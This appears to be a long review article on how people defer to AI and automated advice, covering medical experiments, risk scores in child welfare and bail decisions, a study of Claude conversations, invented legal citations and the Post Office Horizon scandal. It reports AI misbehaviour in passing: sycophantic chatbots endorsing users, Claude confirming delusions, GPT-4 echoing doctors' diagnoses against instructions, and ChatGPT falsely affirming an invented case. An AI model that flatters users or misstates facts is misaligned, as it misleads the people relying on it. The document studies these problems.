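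The total harm depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In Qazi's trial, a wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a correct top diagnosis by a roughly estimated 29 percentage points. At that rate, a chatbot that is wrong in half of all cases would lead to 14 or 15 fewer correct top diagnoses per 100 patients than one that is always right. A chatbot that is wrong in 5% of cases would lead to one or two fewer. The benefit of experience also depends on the error rate. At the rates in Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists would be about 10 points more accurate than inexperienced ones when 30% of suggestions are wrong, but only about 4 points more accurate when 5% are.

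These calculations assume that doctors respond to an error the same way whether errors are rare or common. But doctors who have used a reliable tool for a year may check it less and miss a larger share of its mistakes, while people in an experiment may become suspicious after a few strange answers.

Test sets also contain an unusually high proportion of sick people. Of the 60 mammograms in the Nottingham study, 40 showed cancer, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme may read a hundred normal mammograms in a row. People reading a test set may search harder than they would in screening because they expect to find cancer.

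A written case also has no patient to examine. The junior doctor in the emergency department could ask about the pain again, repeat the heart trace, call a colleague or wait for a second blood test, and any of these might expose a wrong diagnosis. But a wrong diagnosis may also influence which questions she asks and which tests she orders. If the system outputs "acid reflux" and she believes it, she may send the patient home before the second blood test. Experiments that stop at the written diagnosis cannot show how often doctors would correct the mistake through further tests, or how often they would skip those tests because they believed the system.

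## How the system's way of answering changes deference

A chatbot can give the same answer briefly or at length, and present it as certain or as a guess. Users rarely see the evidence behind an answer, so they judge it partly by how it reads. Some experiments change only the wording of an answer, while others change how much the chatbot agrees with the user or when its advice appears.

### Stated confidence and length

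Researchers can often read off the probability a language model assigned to its answer. This probability, the model's confidence, is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information the text conveys in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from GPT-4o for trivia questions.

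In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while the participants' confidence was higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to better answers could reasonably have expected more.

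In the second experiment, 179 people read answers in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in the model's stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

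The hedges sometimes changed the content too. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Faulty explanations like this, as well as the hedges, may have lowered readers' confidence. The replies without explanations avoid this problem because they differ only in the hedge.

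*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives separate reliance rates for dozens of phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be.

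People therefore follow hedged advice less often, whether it is right or wrong. Hedging protects them from wrong advice in particular only if the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses whose stated certainty matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

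But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little to improve on an answer they doubted. A hedge would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a colleague.

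Chatbots also don't yet reliably hedge in the right places. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models put probabilities and uncertainty into words, and found them consistent but poorly calibrated. Giving the models better statistical estimates did not solve the problem, because part of the error arose in the wording.

### Agreement and praise

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. When a system makes its own assessment and agrees with the junior doctor, her diagnosis is more likely to be right. If the system just repeats the diagnosis she typed in, her diagnosis is no more likely to be right than before, but she may feel as sure as if the system had checked it.

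Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

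People who received support rated themselves more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the same order. In the real disputes, they rated the chatbot's competence 8% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

These figures compare the effects of supportive and critical replies. In the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The experiments had no neutral-reply or no-reply group, so they can't show how far the supportive chatbot moved people from the view they would have held anyway. Some of the gap may come from people who accepted the criticism.

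The verdict affected people much more than the tone did. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made half the replies warm and personal and half machine-like, but the tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but were influenced about as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore lower stated trust without lowering reliance.

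In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or always gave both sides and, independently, either praised them or stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
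| Stayed neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

In Sun and Wang's study, agreement seemed less authentic when the chatbot also complimented participants, and perceived authenticity predicted trust. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak (p = 0.033). The praise was also hard to notice, since participants rated the praising chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81 out of 7). The study measured trust by questionnaire, and participants' opinions of self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

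In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but how uncritically they thought it agreed had almost no connection with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Users seem to trust a chatbot less when they notice it grovelling, but not when they notice it agreeing uncritically. If so, removing the compliments and leaving the agreement would make a chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate. Many of Cheng's participants called a chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had simply taken their side.

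### Why explanations often fail

In many experiments, explanations have made people accept more of an AI's advice, both good and bad, although they should help people accept the good and reject the bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

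A newer study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI reports that a persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool's verdict, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

Explanations often fail because checking them takes as much work as solving the problem. Suppose a chatbot claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. It could explain that most large numbers are not prime, which is true but doesn't help the reader check the claim. If it instead explains that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the reader can check with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trying each prime in turn would take 24 divisions. If the claim were false, the product would not be 8,633.

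Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Paying people for accuracy also reduced it. These results support the theory that people skip checks to save effort.

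Most advice does not come with a proof, so a junior doctor can't confirm a diagnosis of reflux by reading why reflux is likely. But if the system identifies an abnormality at a certain point on the heart trace, she can look there and check. This kind of explanation mainly protects her from commission errors, in which she acts on wrong advice, because it won't direct her to an abnormality the system has overlooked.

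### Answering first and delaying the advice

People who have to answer before they see the system's advice can compare it with their own answer. They also notice when they disagree with the system, which may prompt them to look again. However, people tend to favour their first answer even when the adviser is better, so answering first should make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. Delaying the advice gives people time to think, but it gives them no information about whether the advice is right.

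*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three designs with 199 people. One made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

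Such a remedy could raise accuracy in an experiment but lower it in a hospital, because its effect depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose it reduces the share of disagreements in which the junior doctor follows the system by 10 percentage points, but doesn't help her tell good advice from bad. At the accuracies used earlier (70% for her and 90% for the system, with independent errors), she loses 2.7 correct answers per 100 cases by rejecting good advice and gains 0.7 by rejecting bad advice, a net loss of 2. If experimenters have planted errors in half the advice, she loses 1.5 and gains 3.5, a net gain of 2.

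In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if clinicians see AI advice before or after answering, without planting errors. They gave 70 American clinicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise. The AI also compared the two sets of answers and criticised each diagnosis.

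Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups of doctors could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect differences much below 10 points. But the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

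This result would be expected if seeing the advice first increases deference and the advice is usually good. It does not show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. The AI misled some doctors even without planted errors. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer, and Everett and colleagues used this as the score for working without AI. No group took a second look at the case without the AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from the second look itself.

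The AI also seems to have been influenced by the doctor's answers when the doctor went first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had. The model sometimes repeated the doctor's answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. The comparison is rough, because doctors who had already read the AI's list may have tried to add something new. Still, if a doctor enters her diagnosis and the AI then agrees, it may just be repeating her opinion. A safer design would record her diagnosis but withhold it from the AI until the AI had given its own.

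### Reminders and confidence signals

A reminder that AI can make mistakes is the same for every case, so if it has any effect on its own, it should make people follow correct advice less often as well as wrong advice. To follow only wrong advice less often, people need some information about which advice is wrong, which a confidence signal can provide.

Qazi's group tested a reminder and a signal together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 doctors who had AI training, and planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also received a nudge that displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a coloured light.

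Three language models set the light by rating their confidence in each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher across the six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's first trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points after adjustment, so the nudge may have prevented roughly half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with planted errors, the nudge raised scores on those cases by about 15 points.

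The overall score doesn't show whether doctors rejected only the wrong recommendations. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a nudge that made doctors more suspicious of all of them could also have raised the score. Separate results for right and wrong recommendations would help to settle this. A trial that gave some doctors only the reminder and others only the coloured light would show which part worked.

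The light may also be better at detecting planted errors than real ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were rating mistakes they might not have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may share it and express high confidence. A green light would then give a doctor more reason to relax when the recommendation is wrong.

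### What the remedies cost

Everett's doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI answered first and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, a gap of that size would add about half an hour. Hardly anyone in either group disliked the system, and at least 95% said they would use it in their daily work. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI and may have been unusually patient with it. The low ratings in Buçinca's experiment suggest that other users might avoid a system that makes them wait or answer first.

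Confidence signals can also lead people to neglect good advice again. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a red light appears on 8 of those 10 but also on 18 of the 90 where the system is right. The system is still right in 18 of the 26 cases with a red light, or 69%. If the junior doctor ignores its advice in those cases and gets her usual 70% right on her own, she gains almost nothing. She benefits only if the light prompts her to gather new evidence, for instance by repeating the heart trace before she decides.

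## Deference in real use: decision records, chat logs, surveys and incidents

People in an experiment know that they are being studied and that nobody will suffer if they get an answer wrong. Evidence from real use avoids both problems, but researchers who use it rarely know what people would have decided without the machine, and they often don't know whether the machine's advice was right.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

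In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can phone a hotline, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from records such as the family's past welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

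The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real figures, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the score's introduction. They could not have run this as an experiment, because planting errors in real reports of child abuse would be unethical.

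The score did influence which cases the workers sent for investigation. They sent about 45% of all cases both before and after it was introduced, but among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

Still, the workers used their own judgement as well as the score. They sent on 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault had lowered a score. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers sent on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their choices. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

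The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had done the job without a score before. A worker who reads that a family has been investigated several times will probably worry about the children whatever the score is. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

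The 57% is also not comparable with laboratory rates of following wrong advice, because a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced. A family whose true score was just below 18 might still have needed an investigation.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It is hard to tell whether they are right to overrule it, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

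*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and their behaviour helps to show what the strict judges' detainees would have done if released. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient.

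On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The others put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. This fits the theoretical argument that overriding an algorithm helps only people who have other evidence about who is right and can use it. But the study included only 62 judges, according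 to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, so the successful group was about six people.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also covers the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, a figure that is hard to interpret because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations. One analysis of the trial found that the algorithm's recommendations were harsher and less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions. Following the algorithm more often would therefore have made these judges' decisions worse, whereas it would have improved the decisions of most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

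Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research so far does not suggest judges overrely on risk scores. They cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which an algorithm's recommendations became less influential over time. This is some evidence against the fear that officials gradually stop thinking for themselves, although it comes from one state and one fairly simple tool.

### Deference as protection from blame

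Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same, so the judges were probably not responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that judges are less exposed to blame for a mistaken decision when a recommendation supports it.

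Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a similar pattern around elections. Judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Both studies support the theory that people defer partly to shift responsibility.

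An organisation can also build deference into its rules and workload. In Allegheny County, a worker who disagreed with a mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor, so some of the rise from 58% to 71% may reflect the trouble of asking. The county's records contain hundreds of pieces of information about each case, more than a busy worker can read systematically, so workers may rely on the score without thinking highly of it. Training them to be more sceptical would not give them more time or remove the need to persuade a supervisor.

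### Conversations with Claude

Court and agency records cover narrow decisions by officials. For everyday use of chatbots, the largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", a risk that a conversation will lead someone to believe falsehoods, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They stress that this is different from deference, which can be harmless, but two of their categories are close to deference. In one, users ask the chatbot to judge what is right, and in the other, they leave personal decisions to it.

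Language models did most of the reading to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For personal decisions, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life counted as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions were less common, but each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to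 a romantic interest and accepted Claude's messages word for word. A few later came back to say they regretted sending them.

These rates are approximate. In tests, more than 95% of Claude Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a weak standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare categories are also sensitive to small errors. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 50 of the 76 severe cases per 100,000.

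Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. But ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed the error. A company that trains its chatbot on user approval might therefore reward replies that risk disempowering users. However, people who rate replies may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

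Anthropic employed Sharma and McCain and makes both Claude and the models that rated the conversations. It has an interest in low figures, and outsiders cannot check the transcripts, although the researchers published their prompts so that others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding about user approval, because that finding is awkward for Anthropic.

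Even perfect ratings of these conversations would not give a rate of overreliance, because the logs don't show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who copies a message Claude wrote for an ex-partner may have had a worse one in mind.

### What workers report about their thinking

Surveys can cover thoughts that people never type into a chatbot. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), who described 936 examples of using AI at work. The researchers came from Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and Carnegie Mellon University. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). All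 the participants used AI at least once a week, so the survey excluded people who had tried it and given up.

The website 404 Media reported the survey under the headline *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"*. The quoted words come from a passage of argument in the paper, where Lee and colleagues describe an old worry that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the exceptions without enough practice. They did not test whether anyone's abilities had declined.

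Self-reports could not have shown a loss of ability, because thinking less about a task is different from being less able to do it. An accountant who uses a calculator puts less effort into addition but may still add well by hand. People who always work with the AI also have little chance to notice that they have become worse without it. Only a test of unaided performance, with a comparison group, could reveal a loss. Hospitals can sometimes measure this directly by looking at how well doctors perform when the AI is off.

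The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking also has several possible explanations. Confidence may make people check less, but people may also be more confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought. Workers reported both their confidence and their thinking, so a tendency to remember tasks as easy could affect both answers.

Surveys of public trust in AI measure behaviour even less directly. A respondent asked about "AI" may think of a chatbot, a self-driving car or a robot from a film. In one of the experiments on sycophancy, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much either way. A fall in public trust would therefore not prove that people were following less of the advice they get from AI.

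### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases that people then cite in legal documents. Charlotin, a legal researcher based in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). American Legal Blogger (2026) reports that the number of documented cases worldwide had reached 1,598 by 9 June 2026, and that 496 of them involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others probably involved people representing themselves.

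The best-known decision is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, a New York judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He was especially critical of the lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after the airline and the court questioned whether they existed.

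Later penalties vary widely. Charlotin's database lists a May 2026 case in which a California lawyer had to pay $1,000, take further training and send the court's order to the client and the bar. Heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports that an Oregon court ordered another lawyer to pay more than $100,000.

These are unusually clear commission errors, because a lawyer can usually check whether a case exists by looking it up. They show that some professionals skip even an easy check when the consequences could be serious. Answers from specialised legal tools still need checking, even though the tools retrieve real documents before they answer. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

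Lawyers also cannot blame the machine as easily as a judge with a risk score might. England's regulator has warned solicitors that using AI does not reduce their personal accountability, according to Mondaq's *Key Legal Updates For In-house Lawyers* (2026).

### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, institutions believed a computer over the people who ran the branches, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case has accepted a machine's output himself. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, wrongly showed money missing from branches. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and some went to prison. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, but the courts faced the same question of how far to accept a machine's output as proof.

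English law made that output hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

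A defendant could shift the burden of proof to the other side by showing that the software might have been faulty, according to the Expert Witness Institute (2025). But someone running a village post office could hardly inspect Fujitsu's software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists the obstacles as reluctant disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge, including among judges.

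Deference does not explain everyone's part in the scandal. The public inquiry's first volume found that senior and other Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). An employee who knew this and still treated its figures as proof was not deferring to Horizon, though a juror who believed the figures may have been. A judge may have had private doubts but applied the legal presumption. The inquiry's remaining five volumes may clarify who believed what, but its chair wrote in July 2026 that they were still months from publication (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

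Warning jurors that computers make mistakes might help if they believed Horizon too readily. But if the legal presumption that computers work properly decided the case, Parliament would have to change the law, or courts would have to make prosecutors disclose known faults. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in January 2025.

### Why incidents give no rate

One case is enough to prove that a court can wrongly convict someone by accepting a computer's mistake as fact, or that a trained lawyer can fail to check a citation invented by a chatbot. To estimate how often such failures happen, we would also need to know how many times they could have happened and how many failures went unnoticed.

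No figure is available for how many court filings are written with AI, or for what share of the affected filings courts notice. If the 1,598 known cases came from 100,000 filings written with AI, the rate would be about 1.6%. If they came from 10 million, it would be about 0.016%. If courts noticed only half of the affected filings, both rates would double. Charlotin's database doesn't provide either figure, because it is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

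The growth in cases is also hard to interpret. In Canada, Law360 Canada (2026) found seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. People may have become more careless, more of them may have used chatbots, or judges may have checked citations more often. The figures also exclude lawyers who found invented cases in a chatbot's draft and deleted them. A court could estimate how often people who use AI file fictitious citations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and requiring the people who wrote them to disclose whether they had used AI.

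## Experts' own skill after working with AI

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. The operator of an automated plant mostly watches, but may have to take over when something goes wrong, which requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while under inexperienced ones it swings above and below the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and the machine now does the work that maintained them. *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes Bainbridge's point that after long enough spent monitoring, a once experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

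On this argument, the problem gets worse as machines become more reliable. An operator who takes over only once every five years gets almost no practice, unlike one who takes over every week.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and introduced failures. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

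These results support Bainbridge's argument more strongly for cognitive skills than for manual ones. They are only indirect evidence that pilots lost skill, because Casner and colleagues compared levels of automation and did not have the same pilots' scores from years earlier. Keeping track of one's position without a map may always have been harder than the manual tasks.

### Colonoscopies at four Polish centres

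Medicine offers a more direct test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and can remove any growths (polyps). Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

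Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues used existing records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced and in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

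Before AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

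The headline figure may overstate the harm to patients. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after AI was introduced as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). They found cancer in eight patients afterwards and six before. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the results are also compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

### Whether AI caused the fall

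The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Patients were slightly younger after AI arrived (a median age of 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of those under 60. At these rates, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by 6 points. A three-year shift in the median age implies a much smaller drop. More of the patients were also men after AI arrived, which should have raised the rate, because men have more adenomas.

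Unrecorded differences are a bigger concern. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. But these figures leave out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The waiting lists may matter more, because people on them could have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not reveal. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison.

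The size of the fall also varied between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean may have contributed to the large falls at Centres 1 and 3. A centre that does unusually well for three months, partly by luck, will probably do less well in the next three. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the centres that started low, and those fell slightly too. It can therefore explain why some centres fell more than others, but not why the rate fell overall. The overall result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the rate falls from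 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance.

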